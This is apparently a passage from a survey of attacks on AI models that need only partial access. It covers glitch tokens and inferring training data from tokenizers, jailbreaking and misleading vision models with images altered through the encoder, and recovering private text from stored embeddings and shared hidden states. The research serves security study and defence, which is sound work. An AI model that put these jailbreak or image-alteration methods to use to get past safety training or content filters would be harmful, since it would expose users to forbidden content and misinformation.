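Land and Bartolo checked their method on OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training. Their measurements tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude. They then asked the model to repeat the 2% of tokens their method ranked most suspicious, and it failed on 175 of 993. Testing the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens raised the total only to 191. An outsider without the matrix could find the same tokens by testing the whole vocabulary, so the matrix mainly saves effort.

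Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary in the models Land and Bartolo studied. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's seems to be a major cause. GPT-NeoX's developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same collection, and only about 1% of its suspect tokens failed the test. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and about 18% of its suspect tokens failed. Very little text can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several of the strange tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to one document illustrating how long a Java variable name can be.

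These findings carry over to closed models that share a tokenizer with an open one. In 2024, all of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that Land and Bartolo had found in open models with the same vocabulary. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that Llama 2 handles badly, which is consistent with the report that Mistral had built a private model on Llama 2.

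Glitch tokens usually harm users by causing garbled or invented output, which can break a program that passes web text to a model. Land and Bartolo say the tokens may also help people get around a model's safety training, but they did not test this. Developers can run the same check before release and filter the tokens out of inputs.

### Spam in gpt-oss's embedding matrix

OpenAI introduced a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o and kept it for GPT-5 and gpt-oss. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label the vocabulary's Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as pollution, mostly phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had none. GPT-4o could explain only 44% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88%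 of ordinary Chinese ones.

The vocabulary shows that these phrases were common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, but not whether the models were later trained on them. The public weights of gpt-oss provide further evidence. In September 2025, an independent researcher published an analysis of the norms in its embedding matrix.

About 936 tokens had very low norms, around 2. Almost all were reserved entries or bytes that never occur in valid text, which suggests that they never appeared in the training data. The English tokens with the highest norms, up to 247, included " code", " accordingly" and " logic". Among tokens with non-English characters, those with the highest norms, around 200, were mostly Chinese gambling and pornography phrases and words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus.

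The researcher then took about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked GPT-5 four times to translate each one and name its language. A model receives a token as a single unit, without its individual characters, so a correct translation suggests that the token appeared in training. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, was always right.

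The tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The researcher acknowledged that this is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on text from GitHub, because a phrase with many hits there may be common everywhere.

The results also don't show that OpenAI trained on adult websites, because the same phrases appear in spam posted to GitHub, in the block-lists moderators use to filter it, and on ordinary pages. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news site in mC4, a public training collection, where one gambling phrase appeared 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom of the page.

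The norms are hard to interpret. Weight decay should have shrunk the spam tokens' rows like the other 936 if the model had never seen those tokens, but if it had seen them often, it should know what they mean. Critics of the analysis pointed out that several factors affect a norm and that the reasoning depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay. Training small models with and without particular phrases would be a better test. For now, the translations are stronger evidence about training data than the norms, which mainly helped the researcher choose what to ask.

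Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much pollution there was. A token's number in the vocabulary reflects how early byte-pair encoding created it, and so roughly how common it was. They measured this relationship on public text collections, applied it to a token containing the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. OpenAI has not released the data, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

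### Word clusters in the output matrix

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analysed the output matrices of gpt-oss-120b, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B without running the models. It used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a matrix's rows differ most, and listed the tokens that stood out in each direction.

In gpt-oss-120b, the strongest direction picked out punctuation and common English words, and others picked out software terms or Chinese characters. In Gemma, it picked out English words printed with the long s (ſ), which printers stopped using around 1800. Several of Qwen's tightest clusters consisted of Korean characters. Miyashita concluded that Gemma's training data included many digitised old books and that Qwen's included a large amount of Korean.

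Land and Bartolo's results suggest a different reading, that the clusters may reflect which tokens rarely appeared in training. If the rows of barely trained tokens all drift in a similar direction, they would form the same kind of tight cluster. In earlier versions of these models, Land and Bartolo found barely trained tokens that included words with the long s in Gemma and rare Korean characters in Qwen. Miyashita did not compare the clusters with counts from training data, which would have helped to settle the question.

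Some of Qwen's clusters contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. They appeared in both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, so instruction tuning had not removed them from the matrix. Their presence does not mean that the model is likely to use them.

Miyashita suggests that concentrating the matrix in a few strong directions makes Gemma easier to control, but this is untested. He labels as pure speculation the idea that Google designed Gemma's training for this purpose.

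He also proposed a score for finding glitch tokens, based on how strongly each token's row contributes to the matrix's main directions. It flagged 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss-120b, or 4.9% of the vocabulary. He did not test how the model handles them, and the share is well above the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed in other models. Many Chinese gambling phrases had some of the lowest scores, although similar phrases have some of the longest rows in the embedding matrix. Both results can hold because training adjusts the two matrices differently, but they are another reason not to infer a token's frequency directly from the size of its row.

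### What the tokenizer adds

Companies often publish a model's tokenizer so that customers can count the tokens they pay for. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of the tokenizer's merges reveals the mix of text the developer used to build it.

Suppose that English has 30 "th" pairs and one "):" pair per thousand characters, and that Python code has 5 and 15. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" must have been the more common pair in the whole mixture. With s as the share of English,

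30s + 5(1 − s) ≥ s + 15(1 − s)

so at least 26% of the text was English. Every merge adds more inequalities like this one, and thousands of them together leave little room for error. In tests on mixtures of five languages, the estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary, the error was about 1.3 points.

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

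| Tokenizer | Estimated mixture |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 63% code, 3% languages other than English |
| GPT-4o | 39% languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% languages other than English |

The errors for companies' tokenizers are probably larger than in the tests, because the researchers had to guess what kind of text each company used. When they built tokenizers from web pages but analysed them with Wikipedia articles, the error rose about a hundredfold, to 1.7 points. A tokenizer's training text can also differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama model's training data, but the researchers estimated 23% from its tokenizer.

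Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) also tried to tell whether a particular website was in the mixture. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, they built their own tokenizers with and without each site's text and looked for tokens that appeared only when the site was included. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best attack had an AUC of 0.771, which means it had a 77.1% chance of ranking a site that was in the data above one that was not. Guessing would have a 50% chance.

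A year later, *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) raised the score to 0.875 by focusing on rare tokens. A common word becomes a token whether or not a given site is in the data, but a rare string may be frequent enough to become one only if the data includes that site. Larger vocabularies leak more because they contain more rare strings. With a smaller vocabulary of 80,000 tokens, the same method scored 0.750. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the sites that were not in the data, it identified 37% of the sites that were.

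None of the defences Jain and colleagues tested reduced the score to the level of guessing. Even after they removed about 115,000 rare tokens, it was still 0.591. But the researchers in both studies attacked tokenizers they had built themselves, and assumed that the attacker knows the training procedure and can sample similar text. Neither study shows that an outsider could identify a site in a commercial tokenizer's training data with the same accuracy.

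### How much harm does a leaked last layer do?

The two teams that found the leak in 2024 disagreed about what to do. Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for companies to change their APIs, because they thought the benefits to customers and auditors outweighed the harm to companies. They argued that knowing a model's width does not help a competitor build a better model, and that customers who can detect unannounced changes have more reason to trust a provider.

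Carlini and colleagues, who helped companies fix the vulnerability before publishing, worried less about the stolen layer than about attacks that might build on it, such as one that reached deeper layers. They also suggested that an attacker could learn how a company's fine-tuning service works by watching for changes in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues had proposed much the same measurement to hold companies accountable, but an API that gives auditors this information also gives it to competitors.

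The attack still does not extend beyond the output matrix, so the more serious of these worries has not come true. The benefits are also largely hypothetical, since neither team reported an auditor catching a company deceiving anyone.

The most concrete harm is that knowing the output matrix makes other attacks cheaper. Someone who knows gpt-oss-120b's output matrix can calculate all 201,088 scores in an answer from about 2,880 of them. For a closed model, that would cut the cost of collecting complete sets of scores about 70-fold. Attackers can use these sets to imitate a model or recover hidden prompts. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged this but considered the harm small, because other researchers had already shown that both attacks were possible.

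## What can an attacker do with only the image encoder?

An attacker who holds a product's image encoder can alter a picture so slightly that most people won't notice, and the product will misdescribe it almost every time. Forcing one particular wrong description is harder, and worked between 2% and 47% of the time on four open models. An attacker who lacks the product's encoder can use a public one instead. This is less reliable, but researchers have used it to mislead commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

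### Why the encoder matters

The language model receives a picture only as vectors, which the encoder computes and the connector converts. Both steps are fixed calculations, so if the encoder produces the same vectors for two pictures, the language model gets the same input for both and cannot respond to them differently, whatever its size or training. Anyone with the encoder can compute these vectors and learn which pictures the rest of the system will treat alike, without sending the product any requests.

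This can do harm because pictures with similar vectors may not look similar to people, as a much simplified encoder shows. Suppose the encoder computes one of its numbers from 10,000 pixel values by adding half of them and subtracting the other half. If someone nudges every pixel up or down by one unit at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 100. Someone who knows which pixels are subtracted can lower those by one unit and raise the rest by one unit, which moves the total by 10,000. To a person, the picture looks equally unchanged in both cases.

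Real encoders are far more complicated, but they respond to tiny changes similarly enough that knowing the weights matters a great deal. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

The encoder is also a small part of the system. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found that the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the weights in four open models. The share shrinks as the language model grows. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion weights, uses the same encoder as the small version they tested, but there the encoder holds only 0.9% of the weights. An attacker who works on the encoder alone therefore needs much less computing power than one who works on the whole model, and a larger language model does not increase the amount needed.

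### An early demonstration

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should prevent. In 2023, most published jailbreaks that used images required all of the model's weights. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) showed that the image encoder's weights could be enough.

One of their targets was LLaVA, an open model that used CLIP's public image encoder unchanged. The researchers split each forbidden request into vague, harmless text and a picture. The picture looked harmless to people, but the encoder gave it nearly the same vectors as a picture of the forbidden subject. Safety training had mainly taught these models to refuse harmful text, so the text gave them no reason to refuse.

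The researchers tested LLaVA and a second open model, LLaMA-Adapter V2, on eight categories of content that OpenAI prohibits. They ran 6,400 queries, and three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs. The best version of the attack succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The paper attributes the lower figure to LLaMA-Adapter V2's poorer understanding of images and warns against reading it as a sign of safety.

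One variant of the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. It altered pictures to imitate the vectors that CLIP's text encoder gives to a written description of the subject, rather than those of a picture of the subject. CLIP's training pulls pictures and captions together, but their vectors still occupy separate regions. The researchers suspect that the altered pictures ended up with vectors unlike those of any real picture, which the language model could not interpret.

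The person who sends the picture doesn't have to be the attacker. In a further 1,350 queries, Shayegani and colleagues simulated a user who asks for help with an ordinary task, such as writing an email, and unknowingly includes a picture that someone else has altered. The picture's hidden content appeared in the answer 81% of the time on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, again with the best version of the attack.

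These were easy targets by current standards. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that building a vision model on top of a language model can unintentionally remove some of the language model's safety training. The 2023 success rates are good evidence that attackers can use the encoder to get around text-based safety training, but they don't predict how often the same attack would work on a current product.

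### Disrupting a description and choosing one

Zini and colleagues distinguished between an attacker who wants the model to describe a picture wrongly in any way and one who wants it to describe the picture as something in particular. They used 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of photographs. For the second goal, the attacker had to make the model describe the first photograph in each pair as if it were the other. A small language model judged whether descriptions matched.

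| Model | Encoder's share of weights | Any wrong description | The chosen description |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99–100% | 26–30% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93–97% | 2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | almost 100% | 41–47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 94–98% | 9–25% |

The ranges cover three limits on how much the attack could change each pixel. Disruption was already near its maximum at the strictest limit. Even that limit allowed larger changes than most of the other studies described here did, so the results somewhat favor the attacker.

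The gap between the two goals is expected, because almost any large shift in the vectors produces a wrong description, while a chosen description requires vectors close to one particular target. Pairing the photographs at random also made it hard to produce a chosen description, since the two usually had nothing in common. A real attacker could pick an easier pair.

The differences between models are harder to explain. Phi-3.5-Vision almost never gave the attacker's chosen description, although its encoder was as easy to disrupt as Qwen's. The encoder's share of the weights doesn't explain the difference either. Zini and colleagues suggest studying Phi's design, but they do not identify the cause.

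### When the attacker has a different encoder

All of these attacks used the target's own encoder. If a company keeps its encoder secret, the attacker has to build the altered picture on a public one and hope that it also works on the target.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe two obstacles in *Grounding-Driven Attack*: the altered picture must also mislead the target's encoder, and the resulting change must then persist through the connector and the language model. To see how much different models have in common, they divided pictures into small patches and compared the fifth that mattered most to each model. They scored the overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

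The image patches most important to the encoder SigLIP had an overlap score of 0.10 to 0.16 with those of two versions of CLIP. Two random lists would score about 0.11, so the encoders agreed barely more than chance. The patches LLaVA relied on when writing its answer also overlapped with CLIP's by about 0.11, even though LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder. Lists of important patches are a crude way to compare networks, but the result suggests why an attack tuned to the patches most important to one encoder may miss those another model uses.

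The Hong Kong group then designed an attack that concentrates on the parts of a picture that a caption would mention, which different models are more likely to share. Using a single CLIP encoder and no queries to the target, it made LLaVA's description wrong in 55% of cases. The rate was 41% for InternVL3 and 39% for Qwen2.5-VL, whose designs differ more from CLIP-based models. Earlier methods succeeded in 13% to 46% of cases on the same three models.

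Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, estimate more directly how much a mismatch weakens the attack. They studied shopping agents, programs that look at a screenshot of an online shop and choose what to buy. The user asked for the cheapest item, and the attacker altered the photograph of an expensive one. With no attack, the agent chose the expensive item 4% of the time.

| Encoder in the target | Expensive item chosen |
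|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

A different encoder cut the success rate by a third to a half, but even the lowest rate was about ten times the rate without an attack. Qian and Kang call this part of their work preliminary. They also made the altered photographs with two complete open models and assumed that the attacker knew the page layout, so the table doesn't measure an attack that uses the encoder alone. The table is still the best available evidence on how much protection a different encoder gives.

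### Commercial models

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do not disclose the encoders in their main models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) tested how well images altered using public CLIP encoders worked as attacks on those models. They deliberately used a basic technique, about ten years old, to find the least that an attacker could do.

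One experiment used altered versions of eight photographs of real, well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks. Six models were asked five times each whether the event shown was real.

| Model | Called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
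| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

In another experiment, five of six models said an acne drug was safe to take in pregnancy every time the researchers asked, although the drug causes severe birth defects. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. After the researchers altered the photograph of a $50 watch, all the models they tried recommended that watch over a $440 one.

The researchers altered photographs of ten public figures to make each pass for each of the other nine, which produced 90 pictures. As with open models, the pictures more often stopped a model from recognising the real person (84% to 96% of pictures, depending on the model) than made it name the intended one (22% to 54%). The test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people in pictures.

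These models all followed their rules and answered correctly based on their encoders' representations of the images, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does nothing to prevent the attack. Such training can also fail to filter out harmful images. Three image generators refused every request to redraw a set of explicit images, but accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests once the images were altered. The altered images also passed two commercial nudity detectors.

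Pictures with prominent writing were harder to disguise and needed more visible changes, because models read text in pictures well. Long answers sometimes exposed the attack by naming what the model thought it was looking at. An attentive person can sometimes spot the alterations in a large picture. But an attacker can test many versions privately and publish only one that works, so the researchers consider their success rates a lower bound.

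In February 2026, the researchers reported the problem to xAI, whose Grok model answers questions publicly on the social network X. They had received no reply when they published in May.

Newer models do not seem harder to mislead. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, a stronger version of the attack that used three CLIP encoders at once changed the description in 80% of cases for GPT-4o (released in 2024), 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 82% for GPT-5.4 (released in 2026). *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that also needed only public encoders and outperformed earlier ones at forcing chosen descriptions on both open and closed models.

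It is unclear why attacks built with CLIP work so well against models whose encoders are secret. The companies may have started from CLIP or a closely related encoder, or encoders trained on similar pictures and captions may respond to similar things. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to the encoders. The answer matters to a developer choosing between a public encoder and a private one, because a private encoder would protect much better in the first case than in the second.

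### Why jailbreaks rarely transfer

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for altered images that would make one model comply with harmful requests in general and also work on other models. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built for the study, with different encoders, language models and training data.

Unlike the encoder-only attacks, one study's attacks used all of the attacked model's weights. Every altered picture jailbroke the model it was built against, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Pictures built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and took no longer to do so than pictures built against one, but they failed on every model outside the group.

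The attack transferred only to models very closely related to the one attacked. When two models started from identical weights and one had trained on additional data, attacking one raised the other's harmfulness score, which a separate AI model assigned on a scale up to 100%, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model scored about 87.5%. Transfer to later copies of the same model weakened as training continued. Attacks built using eight near-copies of the target came close to the maximum score, but an attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a secret model.

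Schaeffer and colleagues offer one explanation based on the number of possible pictures. A short string of text of the kind used in earlier jailbreaks has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ variants, while a 512 by 512 picture has roughly 10 to the power of 2 million. With so many pictures to choose from, it is easy to find one that exploits only quirks of the attacked models.

This fits with the success of misdescription attacks on commercial models. Models that describe pictures well have to agree roughly on what the pictures show, so a change that makes a photograph resemble something else to one encoder may do the same to another. A general-purpose jailbreak, by contrast, depends on how one particular language model responds to unusual vectors, and there is no reason to expect a second model to respond the same way. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich give much the same explanation for why their pictures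 transferred.

The 2023 attack on LLaVA falls between the two because it produced a jailbreak by making the system misread a picture. It relied on having the right encoder, and whether it would carry over to today's commercial models is an open question. The nudity-filter result suggests that misreading can still get some forbidden requests past a model. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they have not shown that transferable jailbreaks are impossible. They had limited computing power and did not try more sophisticated methods.

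### What the connector adds

In one of their experiments, they took two models with the same encoder, language model and initial connector weights. They trained the first model's connector by itself before training it together with the language model, and trained the second model's connector and language model together from the start. A jailbreak built on the second model did not work at all on the first, which suggests that the way a picture's vectors enter the language model matters a great deal. An attacker who has the encoder but not the connector lacks that information.

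How much the connector helps an attacker depends on its design. The simplest kind converts each of the encoder's vectors separately and passes on as many as it receives, or a fixed fraction of them. A compressed connector, such as the Q-former, reduces them to a small fixed number. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined models in which the simple connector passed on 576 vectors and the Q-former only 32.

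The experiment compared attackers who had different parts of the models by asking the models questions about 2,000 altered pictures. The scores below are averages for four InstructBLIP models, which use the Q-former, and two LLaVA-1.5 models, which use a simple connector. A lower score means a more damaging attack.

| What the attacker had | InstructBLIP (compressed) | LLaVA-1.5 (simple) |
|---|---|---|
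| Nothing (unaltered pictures) | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| The encoder | 43.5 | 69.9 |
| The encoder and a home-made connector of the same design | 40.4 | not tested |
| The encoder and the real connector | 35.9 | 72.1 |

For LLaVA, using the connector made the attack slightly weaker than using the encoder alone. The same was true of attacks on the newer LLaVA-1.6 that used simple connectors the researchers had trained themselves. For InstructBLIP, the real connector lowered the score by another 7.6 points on average, and with a second attack method one model's score fell from 41.5 to 11.5.

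The third row shows what an attacker gains from knowing the connector's design but not its weights. The researchers trained their own Q-former, paired with a different language model from the target's, and gained about 3 points over the encoder alone. Combining three connectors they had trained themselves gained about 5 points. Developers often publish a connector's design in a technical report, so keeping only its weights secret gives incomplete protection. In every case, though, most of the damage came from the encoder.

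The number of vectors did not cause the difference. When the researchers averaged LLaVA's 576 vectors down to 36, attacks through its connector were still no better than attacks through the encoder alone. They recommend simple connectors for systems that need high security, with averaging where speed matters. Comparisons within each model support this, but the InstructBLIP and LLaVA columns are not directly comparable because the models also use different encoders. The Q-former was the only compressed connector they tested.

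### Encoders that resist alteration

The most direct defence is to train the encoder on altered pictures until they no longer mislead it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared several encoders trained this way inside LLaVA in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Their attacker had all of the model's weights, a harsher test than an attack with the encoder alone. The figures are average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures.

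| Encoder | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE, a hardened copy of CLIP | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| CLIP-style encoder trained on altered pictures from the start | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the connector and language model also trained on altered pictures | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE's training keeps its vectors close to CLIP's so that a developer can swap FARE into an existing model, but this limits how much it can improve. The encoder in the third row, which doesn't have this restriction, did better on both measures, but a developer has to train a new connector and retrain the language model to use it. Even the best combination lost about two fifths of its accuracy under attack.

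The loss in ordinary accuracy from hardening an encoder looks small on average but is large for reading text. On questions about writing in unaltered pictures, standard CLIP scored 42.9%, the third-row encoder 39.0% and FARE 31.0%. An encoder hardened only for sorting photographs into categories scored 9.8%. Hardening would therefore reduce accuracy much more in a tool that reads receipts or road signs than in one that captions holiday pictures.

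The order of training matters too. When Malik and colleagues kept the standard CLIP encoder and trained the rest of LLaVA on altered pictures, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. The later layers apparently have nothing stable to learn from if the encoder's vectors are unreliable.

Another defence, which takes less computation, adds random noise to every incoming picture. The noise disrupts much of the attacker's carefully chosen change, which is fragile, but leaves the contents of an ordinary picture recognisable. It raised standard CLIP's accuracy under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the hardened encoders, with little loss on ordinary pictures. It still helped when the attacker knew about the noise, but it failed against an attacker with full access who tailored the attack to the defence. Zhang and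 colleagues at ETH Zurich expect most defences to fail this way, since attackers have quickly broken nearly all earlier proposals.

Checks outside the encoder have worked better than hardening it, where the task allows them. In the shopping test, hardened encoders reduced the attack's success from 82% to between 53% and 58%. A separate step that verified prices before each purchase reduced it to 12%, and combining the two reduced it to 9%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed correctly fell from 96% to 87%. An attacker could target the price check next, as Qian and Kang acknowledge. The check also works only because the price is written where software can read it.

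No such check exists for a question like whether a news photograph is real. For those cases, the ETH Zurich group suggests that cameras sign their pictures cryptographically, so software can detect later changes, and that platforms limit how widely they spread a model's assessments of images.

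## Can partial access expose other people's text?

Often it can. Researchers have rebuilt short texts word for word from the vectors that search systems store. They have also recovered most of a 4,112-token prompt from the hidden states that pass between a model's layers. The weights an attacker needs are usually public, and what leaks is private text that other people store in a system or send to it. (An adapter's weights can also give away text that its owner trained it on.)

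### Why search systems store vectors

A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions from its own documents usually can't fit them all into a prompt. Instead, an encoder turns each passage into a single vector, called its embedding, and gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. These embeddings represent whole passages, unlike the rows of a language model's embedding matrix, which represent single tokens. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it, finds the nearest stored vectors and puts the matching passages into the prompt.

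The vectors are in a vector database, which another company often hosts. The owner sends the host only the vectors. The host returns the ID number of the best match, and the owner looks up the text on its own machines. This seems private, since a person can't make sense of a list of 1,536 decimals.

### Turning a vector back into text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who has a stored vector and can use the encoder that produced it, as any paying customer of a commercial encoder can. The attacker can check a guess at the text by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so the researchers trained one model to make a first guess and another to correct it. In one example, a sentence about a German glass artist, the first guess had the wrong date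 and place of birth, and the fourth guess was perfect.

The ability to check guesses made a large difference. After 50 rounds of correction, the version that used the encoder's feedback got 52% of texts exactly right, and a version without it got 4.2%. A wider search raised the rate further:

| Text | Encoder | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 92% |
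| Web passages | OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Web passages | OpenAI's ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Hospital notes | GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 26% |

The rate of exact recovery understates the harm. The attack recovered the full name in 89% of cases from the hospital notes, where invented names had replaced the patients' real ones. For the 81-token passages, the guesses still scored 84 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap that penalises both missing and extra tokens. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, although search systems often embed much longer passages.

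*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and came close to the original results. After one round of correction, the Wikipedia reconstructions scored 49.4 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping phrases, compared with 50.7 in the original.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to newer commercial encoders. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and ignored differences in capitalization and stray spaces when counting matches.

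| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions and requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The newer encoders are therefore vulnerable too, but the figures don't show whether they are safer or riskier than ada-002. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and did not use the wider search that had helped most in 2023. They also did not measure how many texts the attack would have guessed without the vector. Health questions tend to follow a few stock patterns, which may explain why they were the easiest to recover. The texts were requests to a chatbot, so the 47.4% is weak evidence about medical records. A determined thief could afford the attack, since training it for OpenAI's encoder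 took about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

The easiest defence is to add a little random noise to every stored vector. In the 2023 tests, the right amount lowered search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. Ten times as much noise also ruined the search. But the attack had trained only on clean vectors, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy ones might improve it. They also warn that someone could still infer coarser facts, such as a patient's treatment, from a poor reconstruction, and they recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text itself. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and deletion rules that match the sensitivity of the original text.

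### When the encoder is secret

If a company trains its own encoder and never publishes it, a thief who steals its vectors has no encoder to check guesses against. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get around this by translating vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one, without using the unknown encoder or any text with vectors in both spaces.

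This is possible because different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. If one encoder places a passage about tax closer to one about accounting than to one about football, another probably will too, even though their coordinates are unrelated. A large enough collection of vectors has a distinctive overall shape, and a network can learn to align it with the shape of another collection made from different texts.

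Jha and colleagues trained on vectors for a million 64-token passages from each of two open encoders at a time. Among 8,192 candidates, the correct vector was the nearest to the translation between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. The method worked less well on text unlike its training data. On hospital records, it found the right vector only 1% to 60% of the time when the two encoders had different base models.

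Translated vectors revealed a text's subject more reliably than its wording. The researchers used an existing method to reconstruct text from the translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, then asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. For the best pair of encoders, 80% did. The reconstructions were garbled but included people's names, dates, financial details and lunch orders. In the same test on tweets, up to 67% of reconstructions revealed something about the original.

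The attacker also needs many stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, 50,000 worked nearly as well as a million, but with 10,000 the translation found the right vector only 1% of the time. Keeping an encoder secret therefore gives a small database some protection and makes exact recovery harder for a large one. The database itself still needs guarding, particularly as Jha and colleagues consider their results a lower bound and expect better translation methods.

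### Sharing a model's layers

Many open models are too large for one consumer graphics card. Running Llama-65B, a model Meta released in 2023, takes about six cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Petals, a project by Hugging Face and Yandex researchers, divides a model's layers among volunteers on the internet. The user's computer runs the first layers and sends the hidden states to a volunteer, who runs the next few layers and passes the results on. Other systems split a model the same way between a phone and a company's server. Everyone after the first participant receives one hidden state for each token of the prompt, but not the prompt itself.

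*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts virtually never produce the same hidden states in a transformer, so the states contain enough information to identify the prompt. Many researchers had assumed that several layers of nonlinear arithmetic would scramble the text beyond recovery. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and they reconstructed exact prompts from hidden states.

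The remaining obstacle is computation, but language models process text in order, which reduces the amount needed. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker can recover the tokens one at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token prompts, but this method has only 3.2 million guesses to check. Practical attacks narrow the choices further. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that token-by-token recovery doesn't work on a stored embedding, because it compresses the whole passage into one vector.

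Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, measured what a single dishonest volunteer could learn. The volunteer did the assigned work correctly but kept a copy of the hidden states. Because the model was open, the volunteer could also download all its weights, including the layers other people were running. In tests with four volunteers running Llama-65B, the last one recovered 88.4% of the tokens in prompts taken from airline reviews, after the text had passed through 60 layers. The second volunteer recovered 92.0% after 20 layers. The best earlier method recovered 22.8% from the last position.

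Accuracy was above 90% on medical and legal text. A smaller share of names and other key terms was recovered in full, at 66% for the last participant on the airline reviews, because one wrong token makes the whole name wrong.

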